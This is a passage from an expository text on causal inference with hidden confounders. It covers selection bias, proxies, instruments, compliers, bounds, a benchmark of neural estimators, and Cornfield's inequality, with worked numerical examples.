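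Another counterexample is a dart that lands on a board at random. If region A lies inside region B, a dart that hits A always hits B, so the two events are correlated, and no earlier event screens them off. The usual reply is that the principle applies only to distinct events, and hitting A is a way of hitting B. But two regions can overlap almost completely without either containing the other, and it is hard to say how much overlap makes two events too similar to count as distinct. The same problem arises in ordinary data, for example when a study treats wages and total income as separate variables.

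The most serious challenge to the principle comes from quantum physics. Physicists can prepare pairs of particles so that measurements on them give correlated results, even when the particles are too far apart for a signal to pass between them in time. No common cause, such as one at their source, can account for these correlations if it meets two further requirements. Given the common cause, the result for one particle must not depend on what the experimenter measures on the other, and the common cause must be independent of the experimenters' choices of measurement. Both requirements involve unobserved causes and cannot be tested directly, so the encyclopedia entry concludes that the experiments are not strictly empirical evidence against the principle.

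### Selected samples

Selection on a common effect also produces associations without a common cause, as with the ear and throat infections among a clinic's patients. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* (Chen, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) gives the example of a car that starts only if its battery is charged and its starter motor works. Suppose one car in ten has a flat battery and, independently, one in ten has a broken starter. A garage sees only the 19 per cent of cars that fail to start. Among these, every car with a working starter has a flat battery, but only 10 per cent of those with a broken starter do.

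Chen and colleagues extend Reichenbach's principle to allow selection as an explanation, and let a bidirected edge stand for either selection or a common cause. In the garage example, the bidirected edge between battery and starter gives the right predictions. If the mechanic charges every battery, 47 per cent of the cars (0.09 / 0.19) will start, whereas a model of all cars would predict 90 per cent.

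Carey, Ansanelli and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishability of causal structures under latent confounding and selection*, object that this use of the edge loses information. Suppose X and Y are fair coins, and the data include only cases in which they match. Y is 0 in half of these cases. If an experimenter sets X to 0 before the selection, Y is 0 in every selected case. If a hidden common cause linked X and Y instead, setting X would not affect Y. The garage example avoids this problem because the mechanic charges the batteries after the cars have failed to start. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their models usually give wrong predictions for interventions on variables that influence the selection.

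### What a bidirected edge can stand for

If Reichenbach's principle has exceptions, a bidirected edge does not always represent a hidden common cause. A safer reading is that the exogenous terms of the two variables are dependent, for whatever reason. Identification results rely only on this dependence and the assumption that an intervention leaves the exogenous terms unchanged. Cartwright's factory, for example, fits a model in which one random term enters the equations for both the chemical and the pollutant, even if nothing in the factory corresponds to that term.

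The difference matters if a researcher plans to measure the common cause and adjust for it, because there may be no common cause to measure. Chen and colleagues quote Pearl's advice to assume a bidirected edge between every pair of variables by default, and to delete it only for good reasons, such as when both a common cause and selection bias are unlikely.

### A pattern that reveals a hidden cause

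An association between two variables fits infinitely many graphs if some of them may include hidden variables. Two more measured variables can be enough to show that a hidden cause exists. Suppose the training course has no effect, and the town has no records of driving licences (C). It does know who got a letter about the course (Z1) and who lives near a new factory that hires local people (Z2). Half the residents have a licence, half got the letter and half live near the factory, all independently. The probabilities of taking the course (X) and having a job (Y) are

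P(X = 1) = 0.1 + 0.4C + 0.4Z1

P(Y = 1) = 0.2 + 0.4C + 0.2Z2

The town's records would show the following.

| Residents | Took the course | Have a job |
|---|---|---|
| Got the letter | 70% | 50% |
| Did not get the letter | 30% | 50% |
| Live near the factory | 50% | 60% |
| Live elsewhere | 50% | 40% |
| Took the course | – | 58% |
| Did not take the course | – | 42% |

If the course led to jobs, people who got the letter would have jobs more often, because more of them took the course. They don't, so the course does not lead to jobs. If having a job led people to take the course, those living near the factory would take it more often, but they don't. Neither the letter nor the factory can be the common cause, since each is associated with only one of the two variables. So the course and jobs must have a hidden common cause.

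Selection on the course and jobs can't explain the pattern either. If people who took the course and people with jobs were both more likely to appear in the records, the letter would be associated with jobs in those records. *Latent Variable Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (Dai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same pattern as an example of data that require a hidden variable. The only complication is that selection could have linked two hidden variables, one affecting the course and the other affecting jobs. Carey and colleagues prove that even experiments on the measured variables could not distinguish this from a single hidden cause.

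The FCI (Fast Causal Inference) algorithm searches for such patterns. It starts with an edge between every two variables and deletes an edge if the variables it connects are independent, either outright or given some of the others. Here it keeps the edges between letter and course, course and jobs, and jobs and factory. The letter and jobs are independent without conditioning on the course, so the course must be a collider between them. FCI therefore puts an arrowhead at the course on both of its edges. In the same way, it puts arrowheads at jobs, so the edge between course and jobs has an arrowhead at each end.

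Jaber, Zhang and Bareinboim (2019), in *Causal Identification under Markov Equivalence*, describe the algorithm's output as a graph that represents every causal diagram with the same independences. A circle at the end of an edge means that some of these diagrams have an arrowhead there and others don't. Spirtes, Meek and Richardson (1995), in *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias*, showed that the algorithm is still reliable for samples that may have selection bias if users interpret its output differently, though the output is then usually less informative.

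### Faithfulness

The argument about the letter depends on the faithfulness assumption, which says that the data contain only the independences that the graph implies. Without this assumption, the course could lead to jobs while the letter discouraged people from looking for work, and the two influences could cancel out, leaving the letter unrelated to jobs in the data.

Spirtes and colleagues note that faithfulness can also fail when some variables determine others exactly. They defend the assumption by pointing out that, in common families of models, a model with randomly chosen parameters would almost certainly be faithful.

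In a finite sample, a weak association can look like independence. Suppose the course raises the chance of a job by 0.1. The letter raises the probability of taking the course by 0.4, so it raises the job rate by 0.04. With 1,000 residents, the margin of error for this difference is about 0.06. A test would usually fail to detect the association between letter and jobs, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the course has no effect.

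### When the treatment also has an effect

A hidden common cause usually leaves no such trace if the treatment also affects the outcome. If the course raises the chance of a job by 0.1, the letter is associated with both the course and jobs. The letter and jobs are still associated after conditioning on the course. Among people who took the course, 66 per cent of those who got the letter have a job, compared with 73 per cent of those who did not, because people who took the course without getting a letter are more likely to have a licence.

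A direct arrow from the letter to jobs would produce the same independences, so FCI draws an edge between them and does not detect the hidden licence. FCI uses ancestral graphs, in which two variables can share only one edge, so a bow appears as a single arrow. An analyst who already knows that the letter does not directly influence jobs can infer more, and tests of instruments use this kind of knowledge.

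Data can sometimes rule out a hidden common cause. If the course and jobs had no hidden common cause, the letter would be associated with jobs overall, but not among people who made the same choice about the course. Jaber and colleagues call an arrow "visible" if the independences rule out a hidden confounder in this way.

Assumptions about the form of the equations can allow further inferences. In a causal additive model, each variable is a sum of non-linear functions of its direct causes, plus independent noise. Pham, Maeda and Shimizu (2025), in *Causal Additive Models with Unobserved Causal Paths and Backdoor Paths*, give conditions under which data from such a model determine the direction of the arrow in a bow graph. These conditions always involve measured variables besides X and Y.

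In one of their examples, W influences V, V influences X through something unmeasured, and X influences Y. X and Y also share a hidden cause. The direction of the arrow between X and Y follows in two steps:

1. Subtracting the right function of X from Y leaves a remainder that is independent of V. This remainder consists of the hidden cause's contribution and noise. If X is left out of the analysis, no choice of functions makes what is left of V and Y independent. X must therefore be a direct cause of V or of Y.
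2. W is independent of X given V. If X caused V, then V would be a collider between W and X, and conditioning on it would link them. So X does not cause V, and must cause Y.

The algorithm's guarantee assumes that ordinary regressions will find suitable functions whenever they exist. This is a strong assumption, since a hidden common cause of X and Y distorts the curve that a regression of Y on X produces. In simulations with 500 cases and 10 of 40 variables measured, the algorithm was more accurate overall than the one it builds on. It recovers the directions of influence but not the sizes of effects.

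### One hidden cause with many effects

A hidden cause is easier to detect when it influences many variables, because conditioning on the other measured variables can't remove the association between any two that it influences. Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, in *Causal Discovery with Hidden Confounders using the Algorithmic Markov Condition*, therefore look for groups of variables that are all associated with one another and check whether adding a hidden cause gives a simpler description of the data.

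Suppose a hidden cause with variance 1 affects four variables with strengths 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and nothing else links them. The covariance of any two variables is then the product of the two corresponding strengths. The four variables can be split into two pairs in three ways, and multiplying the covariances of the two pairs gives 0.3024 each time (0.72 × 0.42, 0.63 × 0.48 and 0.54 × 0.56). Without a hidden cause, these three products would be equal only by coincidence.

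Kaltenpoth and Vreeken prove that the hidden causes in a linear model with normally distributed variables can be recovered if each influences at least four variables of its own and there are few other arrows into each group. They also prove that, with enough data, their criterion does not indicate a hidden cause where none exists, although it may miss real ones.

This guarantee applies to unselected samples. Dai and colleagues show that selection can also make the three products equal when there is no hidden common cause. In their example, they start with four independent variables and keep only the cases in which a weighted sum of the four falls within a certain range.

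Other patterns can be explained only by selection. Suppose four variables are linked in a ring, and each is independent of the one opposite only when the other two are held fixed. Then none of them can be a collider between its neighbours, so each must cause a neighbour or influence the selection. Without selection, the arrows would have to run in a circle around the ring, which the models do not allow. Dai and colleagues extend this kind of reasoning to hidden variables measured through questionnaires. Their results for Canada, China and Germany in the World Values Survey suggest that people's trust in others affects whether they take part in the survey. Dai and colleagues have not yet worked out all the cases in which selection and hidden causes can be told apart.

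### Negative controls

Epidemiologists often check for hidden confounding with a negative control, a comparison where the treatment cannot have an effect. If a difference still appears, something other than the treatment must have produced it.

One type uses an outcome that the treatment cannot affect. In the original training example, suppose that 30 per cent of residents with a driving licence got a parking fine in the year before the course, and nobody else did. The town records fines but not licences. Of the people who took the course, 24 per cent had been fined, compared with 6 per cent of the others. The course cannot have caused fines from the year before, so the groups must have differed already.

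The other type uses a treatment that cannot affect the outcome. Suppose the training centre also offers free swimming, which does not help anyone find a job. Half of the licence holders and a tenth of the other residents go swimming, whether or not they take the course. Among the 500 people who did not take the course, 38 of the 90 swimmers have a job (42 per cent), compared with 102 of the 410 others (25 per cent). This suggests that whatever makes it easier to reach the centre also makes it easier to find work.

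Negative controls depend on assumptions as well. If parking fines had led people to take the course to earn more money, the difference in fines could arise without a hidden common cause. A control that shows no difference does not rule out confounding either, because ambition could lead people both to take the course and to find jobs without affecting their parking.

The gap in fines is 0.18, but the bias in the job comparison is 0.24, because a licence raises the chance of a fine by 0.3 and the chance of a job by 0.4. The town could calculate the bias from the gap only if it knew the ratio between these two effects, which it cannot get from its records.

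## Assumptions that restore identification

The town can't work out from parking fines alone how much of the gap in job rates comes from driving licences. But it also knows who swims at the training centre, and the data on fines and swimming together are enough to calculate the effect of the course. Like every other method for dealing with a hidden confounder, this calculation needs assumptions beyond those in the bow graph.

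### Two proxies

A proxy is a measured variable that reflects a hidden confounder. For example, fines and swimming are both proxies for having a driving licence.

| Took the course | Swims | Residents | Fined | Have a job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 210 | 28.6% | 68.1% |
| Yes | No | 290 | 20.7% | 57.6% |
| No | Yes | 90 | 16.7% | 42.2% |
| No | No | 410 | 3.7% | 24.9% |

Swimming affects neither fines nor jobs, so among people who took the course, swimmers have more of both only because more of them have a licence. Their job rate is 10.5 percentage points higher than non-swimmers' and their fine rate is 7.9 points higher. Dividing the first difference by the second gives 1.33, the missing ratio (0.4 / 0.3).

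In the whole town, 15 per cent of people had a fine, and sending everyone on the course would not change that. To find the job rate if everyone took the course, the town can start with the non-swimmers who took it and adjust their fine rate from 20.7 to 15 per cent. This lowers their job rate by 5.7 × 1.33 = 7.6 points, to 50 per cent. To find the job rate if no one took the course, the town can start with the non-swimmers who did not take it and adjust their fine rate from 3.7 to 15 per cent. This raises their job rate by 15.1 points, to 40 per cent. The difference between the two job rates is 10 percentage points, which is the true effect.

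Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder*, derive the general formula. Let U be a hidden confounder with k possible values, and let Z and W be proxies that also have k values each. They assume that

- W is independent of Z and the treatment X, given U;
- Z is independent of the outcome Y, given U and X.

Here Z is swimming and W is the fines. The assumptions allow Z to affect the treatment and W to affect the outcome.

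For a given treatment x, write P(W | Z, x) for the matrix that has a column for each value of Z and lists the probabilities of the values of W in that column. Define the other matrices in the same way, with P(y | Z, x) and P(y | U, x) as single rows. The two assumptions then give

P(W | Z, x) = P(W | U) × P(U | Z, x)

P(y | Z, x) = P(y | U, x) × P(U | Z, x)

If P(W | Z, x) has an inverse, the first equation can be solved for P(U | Z, x). Substituting the result into the second and rearranging gives

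P(y | U, x) = P(y | Z, x) × P(W | Z, x)⁻¹ × P(W | U)

Now multiply both sides by the column of probabilities P(U). The left side becomes the adjustment formula for U, and P(W | U) × P(U) on the right is simply P(W). The result is

P(y | do(x)) = P(y | Z, x) × P(W | Z, x)⁻¹ × P(W)

Every term on the right comes from the records. The accuracy of the proxies, P(W | U), cancels out, so the method doesn't require it. An earlier method by Manabu Kuroki and Pearl had to work out this accuracy first, which requires stronger assumptions.

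### When proxies fail

An analyst can check from the data whether the matrix has an inverse. If each proxy has two values, the fine rate must differ between swimmers and non-swimmers within each treatment group. Each proxy also needs at least as many values as the hidden confounder. If ambition were hidden as well as licences, there would be four kinds of resident, and two yes-or-no proxies would generally not be enough.

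If Z has too few values but W has enough, Miao and colleagues can still test whether the treatment has any effect. If it has none, differences in W must fully account for the differences in outcomes between groups defined by treatment and Z. The test requires more of these groups than W has values.

The independence assumptions are harder to check. Suppose swimmers make useful contacts at the pool, which raises their chance of a job by 0.05. The formula then attributes too much of the gap between swimmers and non-swimmers to licences, and its estimate of the course's effect falls from 0.10 to 0.02. The error is larger than the violation that caused it because swimming and fines are weak indicators of having a licence.

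For continuous variables, the matrix equation becomes an integral equation, which is much harder to solve from data, but the linear case remains simple. Suppose that Y = aX + dU plus noise, W = gU plus noise, and the average of U given Z and X is c₁Z + c₂X. Regressing Y on Z and X then gives the coefficients dc₁ for Z and a + dc₂ for X, and regressing W on Z and X gives gc₁ for Z and gc₂ for X. Multiplying the Z coefficient from the first regression by the ratio gc₂ / gc₁ from the second gives dc₂, and subtracting this from the X coefficient in the first regression gives the effect a.

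One proxy is enough if its accuracy is known, for example from the pilot study on licence records. If one record in ten is wrong at random, 370 of the 500 people who took the course appear as licence holders. The true number t satisfies 0.9t + 0.1 × (500 − t) = 370, so t is 400. The same calculation for the people with jobs recovers the rest of the table, and adjustment then gives 0.10. If half the records were wrong, t would drop out of the equation and the method would fail.

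*Identifying Causal Effects Using a Single Proxy Variable* (Vollmer, Pfister and Weichwald, 2026) extends this result to continuous confounders. The proxy must be a known function of the confounder plus independent noise with a known distribution. The function must give different values for different levels of the confounder, and many common noise distributions work, including the normal. The method does not work if the proxy depends on the square of a confounder that can be positive or negative, because confounder values of 2 and −2 then give the same distribution of the proxy.

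### Many treatments

Researchers sometimes study many treatments at once, such as dozens of drugs that doctors prescribe partly according to how ill a patient is. If nobody recorded how ill each patient was, the drugs still provide information about it, since a patient who takes many of them is probably very ill. Yixin Wang and David Blei based a method called the deconfounder on this idea. The analyst fits a model in which the treatments are independent of one another given a hidden variable, estimates this variable for each person, and adjusts for the estimate. Wang and Blei assume that no hidden confounder affects only one of the treatments, since such a confounder would not show up in the associations among them.

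Alexander D'Amour published counterexamples in *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2019), and Elizabeth Ogburn and colleagues published others. A linear example shows the difficulty. Suppose severity U has variance 1, and the dose of each of three drugs equals U plus independent noise with variance 1. All variables are normally distributed. In one model, the drugs do nothing and the outcome is 0.4U plus noise. In another, severity has no effect on the outcome and each drug has an effect of 0.1. The covariance between each dose and the outcome is 0.4 in the first model and 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 1) = 0.4 in the second. If the noise is set so that the outcome also has the same variance in both models, they produce the same distribution of doses and outcomes.

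The deconfounder can't distinguish between them because its best estimate of severity is a quarter of the sum of the three doses, which adds no information to a regression that already includes the doses.

With more drugs, the estimate of severity improves and the models differ less in the effect of each drug. In the second model, each of n drugs has an effect of 0.4 / (n + 1), which is 0.004 for 99 drugs. But raising all 99 doses together by one unit each still changes the outcome by almost 0.4 in the second model and not at all in the first.

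Adams (2024), in *Causal Inference and Causal Discovery with Latent Variables*, gives conditions under which the method is justified. The treatments must be independent given the confounder, which rules out treatments that affect one another, and the confounder must be recoverable from the treatments. In his model, the treatments have linear effects on the outcome, while the confounder's effect can take any form. He also derives how errors in recovering the confounder carry over to the estimated effects.

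D'Amour recommends adding proxies for the confounder, which he thinks would often require only a little more data. If the confounder also affects a second outcome, and the two outcomes are independent given the confounder, each outcome can serve as a proxy when estimating effects on the other.

### Instruments

Instead of measuring traces of the confounder, researchers can look for variation in the treatment that has nothing to do with it. An instrument is a variable that provides such variation. It must meet three conditions:

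- It is associated with the treatment.
- It is independent of the hidden confounders.
- It affects the outcome only through the treatment.

In a linear model, let X = bZ + E and Y = aX + F, where Z is the instrument and the errors E and F are correlated because of a hidden confounder. Z is independent of both errors, so taking covariances with Z gives

cov(Z, Y) = a × cov(Z, X) + cov(Z, F) = a × cov(Z, X)

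and the effect is

a = cov(Z, Y) / cov(Z, X)

If the instrument has two values, this is the difference in the outcome between the two groups divided by the difference in treatment.

Suppose that a second town sends letters about a training course to 1,000 residents chosen at random, and compares them with 1,000 others.

| | Took the course, job | Took the course, no job | No course, job | No course, no job |
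|---|---|---|---|---|
| Got the letter | 390 | 310 | 60 | 240 |
| Did not get the letter | 140 | 60 | 260 | 540 |

The job rate is 30 percentage points higher among people who took the course than among those who did not, but this difference may be due to hidden confounders. The letter raised uptake from 0.20 to 0.70 and the job rate from 0.40 to 0.45. If the course has the same effect on everyone, that effect is 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.10.

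The letter must affect jobs only through uptake. If it also listed vacancies, and this raised the job rate by a further 0.02, the ratio would be 0.07 / 0.50 = 0.14. If the letter raised uptake by only 0.05, the same 0.02 would add 0.40 to the estimate. A small violation therefore causes a large bias when the instrument has little effect on the treatment.

The ratio uses only group averages, so the data on courses and jobs need not come from the same people. This helps in biology, where measuring the activity of a cell's genes often destroys the cell. *Many Experiments, Few Repetitions, Unpaired Data, and Sparse Effects* (Schur, Pfister and colleagues, 2026) treats experimental conditions as instruments and combines gene measurements from some cells with growth measurements from others. When there are several treatments, the conditions must shift them in enough different ways to separate their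 effects, unless only a few of the treatments affect the outcome. If each condition has only a few cells, errors in the average treatment level bias the usual estimators, however many conditions there are. Schur and colleagues correct this bias by splitting the treatment measurements and combining separate parts.

### Compliers

The ratio identifies the average effect only if the effect is the same for everyone, or at least does not vary with what determines how people respond to the letter. The assumption is necessary because some people's choices do not depend on the letter.

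Residents fall into four groups. Always-takers take the course whether or not they get a letter, and never-takers skip it either way. Compliers take it only if they get a letter, and defiers only if they don't. Monotonicity is the assumption that there are no defiers. Under this assumption, 20 per cent of residents in the example are always-takers, since that share took the course without a letter. Similarly, 30 per cent are never-takers, and the remaining 50 per cent are compliers.

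The letter has no effect on always-takers and never-takers, so the whole 0.05 difference in job rates comes from the compliers. The average effect on compliers is 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.10, which Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens called the local average treatment effect.

The table also gives the compliers' job rates. Among people with a letter, 390 took the course and have a job. Judging by the group without a letter, 140 of these are always-takers, so 250 of the 500 compliers have a job after taking the course. Among people without a letter, 260 did not take the course and have a job. Of these, 60 are never-takers, so 200 of the 500 compliers have a job without the course. Nobody can list the compliers by name, because a person who got a letter and took the course may be an always-taker.

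If some people are defiers, the ratio may not equal the effect on any group. The same table fits a town with 60 per cent compliers, 10 per cent defiers, 10 per cent always-takers and 20 per cent never-takers. In this town, the course raises the chance of a job by 0.15 for compliers and 0.40 for defiers. The ratio is (0.6 × 0.15 − 0.1 × 0.40) / 0.50 = 0.10, which is below both effects.

### Bounds from an instrument

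Even without monotonicity, an instrument limits the average effect for the whole population. Alexander Balke and Pearl showed in 1997 how to calculate the limits. They sort people into four types by how the letter affects whether they take the course, and into four types by how the course affects whether they have a job. The course helps one type, harms another, and makes no difference to those who would have a job either way or to those who would have none either way. This gives 16 combinations. Because the letter is random, each combination makes up the same share of both groups, and each cell of the table is a sum of some of these shares. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising under such constraints, then finds the lowest and highest effects that fit the table.

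For this table, a simpler argument gives the same limits. In the group with letters, 39 per cent took the course and have a job, and 31 per cent took it and have no job, so the job rate if everyone took the course is between 0.39 and 0.69. In the group without letters, 26 per cent did not take the course and have a job, and 54 per cent did not take it and have no job, so the job rate if nobody took the course is between 0.26 and 0.46. The effect lies between 0.39 − 0.46 = −0.07 and 0.69 − 0.26 = 0.43. Ignoring the letter would give a no-assumption interval from −0.345 to 0.655.

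The interval is 0.50 wide, which is the combined share of always-takers and never-takers under monotonicity. Assuming no defiers does not narrow it, because the assumption does not restrict how the course would affect people who never take it. If everyone complied, the interval would shrink to a point, as in an ordinary randomised trial.

### Refuting an instrument

Data can sometimes show that a variable is not a valid instrument. Suppose 60 per cent of people with a letter took the course and have a job, and 50 per cent of people without a letter took the course and have no job. If the letter is random and affects jobs only through the course, then at least 60 per cent of residents would have a job if they took the course, and at least 50 per cent would not. These shares add up to 110 per cent, so the letter can't be a valid instrument.

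Pearl published the general test in 1995. For each combination of treatment and outcome, it uses the highest share of people with that combination in any of the instrument's groups. For each treatment, these shares are then added over the outcomes, and the sum cannot exceed one if the instrument is valid. In the second town, the sum is 0.39 + 0.31 = 0.70 for the course and 0.26 + 0.54 = 0.80 for no course, so the letter passes. But it would also pass if it directly raised the job rate by 0.02. The test detects only large violations. Zou, Li and Lin (2026) describe the second and third conditions for an instrument as generally untestable in *Using Heteroscedasticity for Causal Discovery under Hidden Confounding*.

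Monotonicity has stricter consequences. If there are no defiers, everyone who would take the course without a letter would also take it with one. So the share of people who took the course and have a job must be at least as high among those with a letter as among those without one, and the same goes for the share who took it and have no job.

Researchers can check several candidate instruments against one another. Geneticists often use gene variants as instruments, but a variant may affect the outcome through other traits as well. In a linear model where the effect is the same for everyone, all valid instruments give the same ratio. If five variants give ratios of 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.40, and more than half of them are valid, the effect must be 0.10. A weaker assumption, the plurality rule, is that valid instruments outnumber any group of invalid ones that give the same wrong ratio.

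### Changing variance

Some methods work even if no candidate instrument is valid. The economist Arthur Lewbel published one in 2012 that uses differences in how much the treatment varies. Suppose that a region has two districts, which may differ in their job markets, and that the unexplained variation in hours of training (X) is larger in one than in the other. Within each district, let X = E and Y = aX + F, measured as differences from the district's averages. The covariance between X and Y in each district is

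a × var(E) + cov(E, F)

where the second term comes from the hidden confounder. If this term is the same in both districts, subtracting one covariance from the other removes it, and dividing by the difference in variance gives a.

| District | Variance of X | Part of covariance due to effect | Part due to confounder | Slope of Y on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| Second | 0.75 | 0.075 | 0.06 | 0.18 |

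The covariances are 0.085 and 0.135, a difference of 0.05, so the effect is 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.10. Unlike an instrument, district may affect Y directly, because the calculation compares people only within districts.

The extra variation must come from something other than the confounder. If the confounder contributed 0.10 instead of 0.06 to the covariance in the second district, the estimate would be 0.09 / 0.50 = 0.18. The method also fails if the variance is the same in both districts, since the denominator is then zero.

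Zou and colleagues extend this idea to networks of many variables in which the directions of the arrows are unknown. They require that the product of any two variables' errors is uncorrelated with the auxiliary variables, such as district. With several auxiliary variables, the method can also determine the directions of the arrows. If X causes Y, the covariance of X and Y changes with each auxiliary variable in proportion to the change in the variance of X, but generally not in proportion to the change in the variance of Y. The algorithm uses relationships like this to find variables that do not affect any others, removes them, and repeats the search until it has the causal order. It then estimates the size of each effect. They apply the method to networks of genes that regulate one another.

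### Noise that is not normal

The shape of the noise distribution can also help. In the linear model X = gU + N₂ and Y = aX + dU + N₃, a shock to the private term N₂ changes Y by a for each unit of change in X, while a shock to the confounder U changes Y by a + d/g. With the values used for the training course (a = 0.1, g = 0.6 and d = 0.4), these slopes are 0.10 and 0.77. If large shocks are rare, a scatter plot will show points spread along lines with these two slopes, as well as vertical scatter from N₃. If all the terms are normally distributed, the points form an ellipse and we can't recover either slope.

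This reduces the possible effects to two but does not show which slope belongs to the confounder. Adams explains the mathematics behind such results. Many different models produce the same covariances, but averages of products of three or more variables can often be split into contributions from separate sources in only one way. For normal variables, these averages give no information beyond the covariances.

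The two slopes also depend on the confounder acting linearly. Tramontano, Drton and Etesami (2024), in *Parameter Identification in Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Models under General Confounding*, allow it to act in any way but keep the effects between measured variables linear. Data from the bow graph are then again compatible with any effect. Their graphical criterion determines exactly which effects are identified in larger graphs, apart from exceptional cases. With an instrument, for example, the effect is the ratio of covariances unless the instrument has no effect on the treatment.

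### Known constraints on the model

Researchers sometimes know facts about a model's equations that its causal graph does not show. To use this knowledge, *Constrained Identifiability of Causal Effects* (Chen and Darwiche, 2024) defines identification over only the models that fit the graph and satisfy the known constraints, instead of all models that fit the graph. Adding a constraint removes models, so it can make an unidentified effect identified but cannot make an identified effect unidentified.

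For example, suppose that a hidden confounder affects who takes the course but does not affect jobs among people who have taken it, because the course assigns jobs by lottery. Then P(y | x, u) equals P(y | x) for people who took the course, and

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(u) × P(y | x, u) = P(y | x)

The job rate if everyone took the course therefore equals the observed rate among those who did. The job rate if nobody took it is still unknown, because the confounder may affect jobs among those who did not.

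Another useful constraint is that some variables are exact functions of their direct causes, even if the functions are unknown. Chen and Darwiche write the causal effect as a network of additions and multiplications and use the constraints to simplify it. If they can rewrite the simplified network without hidden variables, the effect is identified. With no special constraints, suitably built networks identify every effect that the ID algorithm does. Chen and Darwiche do not yet have a complete method for the other kinds of constraint.

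Certain observed distributions can also identify an effect that is not identified in general, and Chen and Darwiche give a graph in which this happens. It never happens in the bow graph if all combinations of treatment and outcome occur.

### Comparing the methods on the same data

The methods described so far are hard to compare because each has its own examples. Jung and colleagues designed their September 2026 benchmark to solve this problem. It contains 40 artificial populations, each with 1,024 people whose records the software may use and 100 others whose treatment effects it must predict. Each population has 50 recorded characteristics, a treatment with two values and one confounder.

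For each population, the benchmark provides four views of the same people: one with the confounder, one with a mediator that satisfies the front-door criterion, one with an instrument, and one with two proxies. All assumptions hold by construction, and the confounder does not change the size of anyone's treatment effect, so the four views identify the same effects. In the instrument view, the effect on compliers equals the average effect among people with the same characteristics.

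Jung and colleagues compare two approaches. In the first, three neural networks pre-trained on simulated causal problems (CausalPFN, Do-PFN and CausalFM) predict the effects directly. In the second, TabPFN, the network for predictions from tables, estimates the quantities in each view's formula, which then gives the effect. The table shows each method's average squared error, with the lowest in each row in bold.

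| View includes | TabPFN with formula | CausalPFN | Do-PFN | CausalFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder | **0.143** | 0.208 | 0.360 | 0.233 |
| Mediator | **0.154** | 0.485 | 0.368 | 0.551 |
| Instrument | 0.336 | 0.518 | 0.371 | **0.258** |
| Two proxies | **0.181** | 0.243 | 0.347 | 0.240 |

The true effects average about 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. Predicting the correct average for everyone would give an error of about 0.25, and predicting no effect for anyone would give about 0.50. CausalFM's winning score with an instrument is therefore no better than predicting the correct average for everyone.

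The formulas are least accurate when their denominators are close to zero. As Jung and colleagues weakened the instrument, TabPFN's average error with the ratio formula rose from 0.336 to 1.145, and then to about 19 million at the weakest setting. CausalFM's error stayed at about 0.25. With less informative proxies, TabPFN's error with the proxy formula rose from 0.181 to 0.442, while CausalFM's rose only to 0.301.

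The formulas are more useful than the extra variables alone. When TabPFN received these variables as ordinary inputs and predicted outcomes with and without treatment, its errors were higher in all four views than with the formulas. Adding the instrument this way made the predictions worse than leaving it out, as expected from bias amplification.

Jung and colleagues also changed the populations. Reversing the confounder's influence on the outcome left the true effects unchanged but substantially changed CausalPFN's predictions. When they doubled the true effects, Do-PFN's predictions did not change to match. TabPFN with the formulas generally handled both changes better.

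One comparison used outcomes measured before treatment in three randomised trials, so the true effect was zero. A version of TabPFN had the lowest error in two of the trials, and CausalFM had the lowest in the third.

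## How strong hidden confounding must be, and how strong it has proved

Researchers often have no instrument, proxy or mediator they trust. They can still calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to produce the association in their data, and then judge whether such a confounder is plausible. This method, called sensitivity analysis, began with the dispute over smoking and lung cancer in the 1950s.

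### Fisher's gene

In 1950, the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published a study in which smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. Fisher objected in a 1957 letter that smoking and cancer might be "both influenced by a common cause, in this case the individual genotype" (quoted in Ding and VanderWeele, 2014, *Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference*). He also pointed out that identical twins had more similar smoking habits than fraternal twins, which suggested that genes influence smoking.

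One reply to the genetic hypothesis was that gene frequencies change over many generations, while deaths from lung cancer had risen sharply within a few decades. In a 1971 report, the Royal College of Physicians called this the chief reason for rejecting the hypothesis. Burch (1977), who still defended it, answered in *The Biology of Cancer* that recorded death rates had risen at about the same time in both sexes, although women took up cigarettes about 30 years after men. *Causation, mediation and explanation* nevertheless holds that the time trends effectively refuted Fisher.

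### Cornfield's inequality

In 1959, the statistician Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues asked how strong Fisher's gene would have to be. Suppose that smoking has no effect on cancer. Let f₁ be the share of smokers who carry the gene and f₀ the share of non-smokers who do, and let r₁ and r₀ be the risks of cancer with and without the gene. The ratio of the smokers' risk to the non-smokers' risk is then

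R = [f₁r₁ + (1 − f₁)r₀] / [f₀r₁ + (1 − f₀)r₀]

Multiply the denominator by f₁, multiply the numerator by f₀, and subtract the second product from the first. Most terms cancel, which leaves r₀(f₁ − f₀). This is not negative if the gene is more common among smokers, so

f₁ / f₀ ≥ R

A gene that explains a ninefold risk must therefore be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If more than one non-smoker in nine carried it, it could not explain the risk, because more than 100 per cent of smokers would have to carry it. In 1978 James Schlesselman added that the gene must also raise the risk of cancer at least ninefold, because the numerator of R is at most r₁, the risk with the gene, and the denominator is at least r₀, the risk without it.

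Geneticists have since found variants of the kind Fisher imagined. Studies in 2008 linked variants in a region of chromosome 15 to lung cancer, and the same variants are associated with heavier smoking. But each copy raises the odds of lung cancer by only about 30 per cent, far too little to account for a ninefold risk.

The inequality is less useful for weaker associations. In an early study, smokers had 1.7 times the non-smokers' risk of dying from coronary artery disease. In another study, smokers were 2.6 times as likely to have a bad temper. Bad temper therefore meets Cornfield's condition, and ruling it out would require knowing how much it raises the risk of coronary death.

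### The E-value

Cornfield's condition and Schlesselman's each concern one side of the confounder. A stricter condition combines them. Write ρ for f₁ / f₀ and γ for r₁ / r₀. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula for R by r₀ gives

R = [1 + (γ − 1)f₁] / [1 + (γ − 1)f₁ / ρ]

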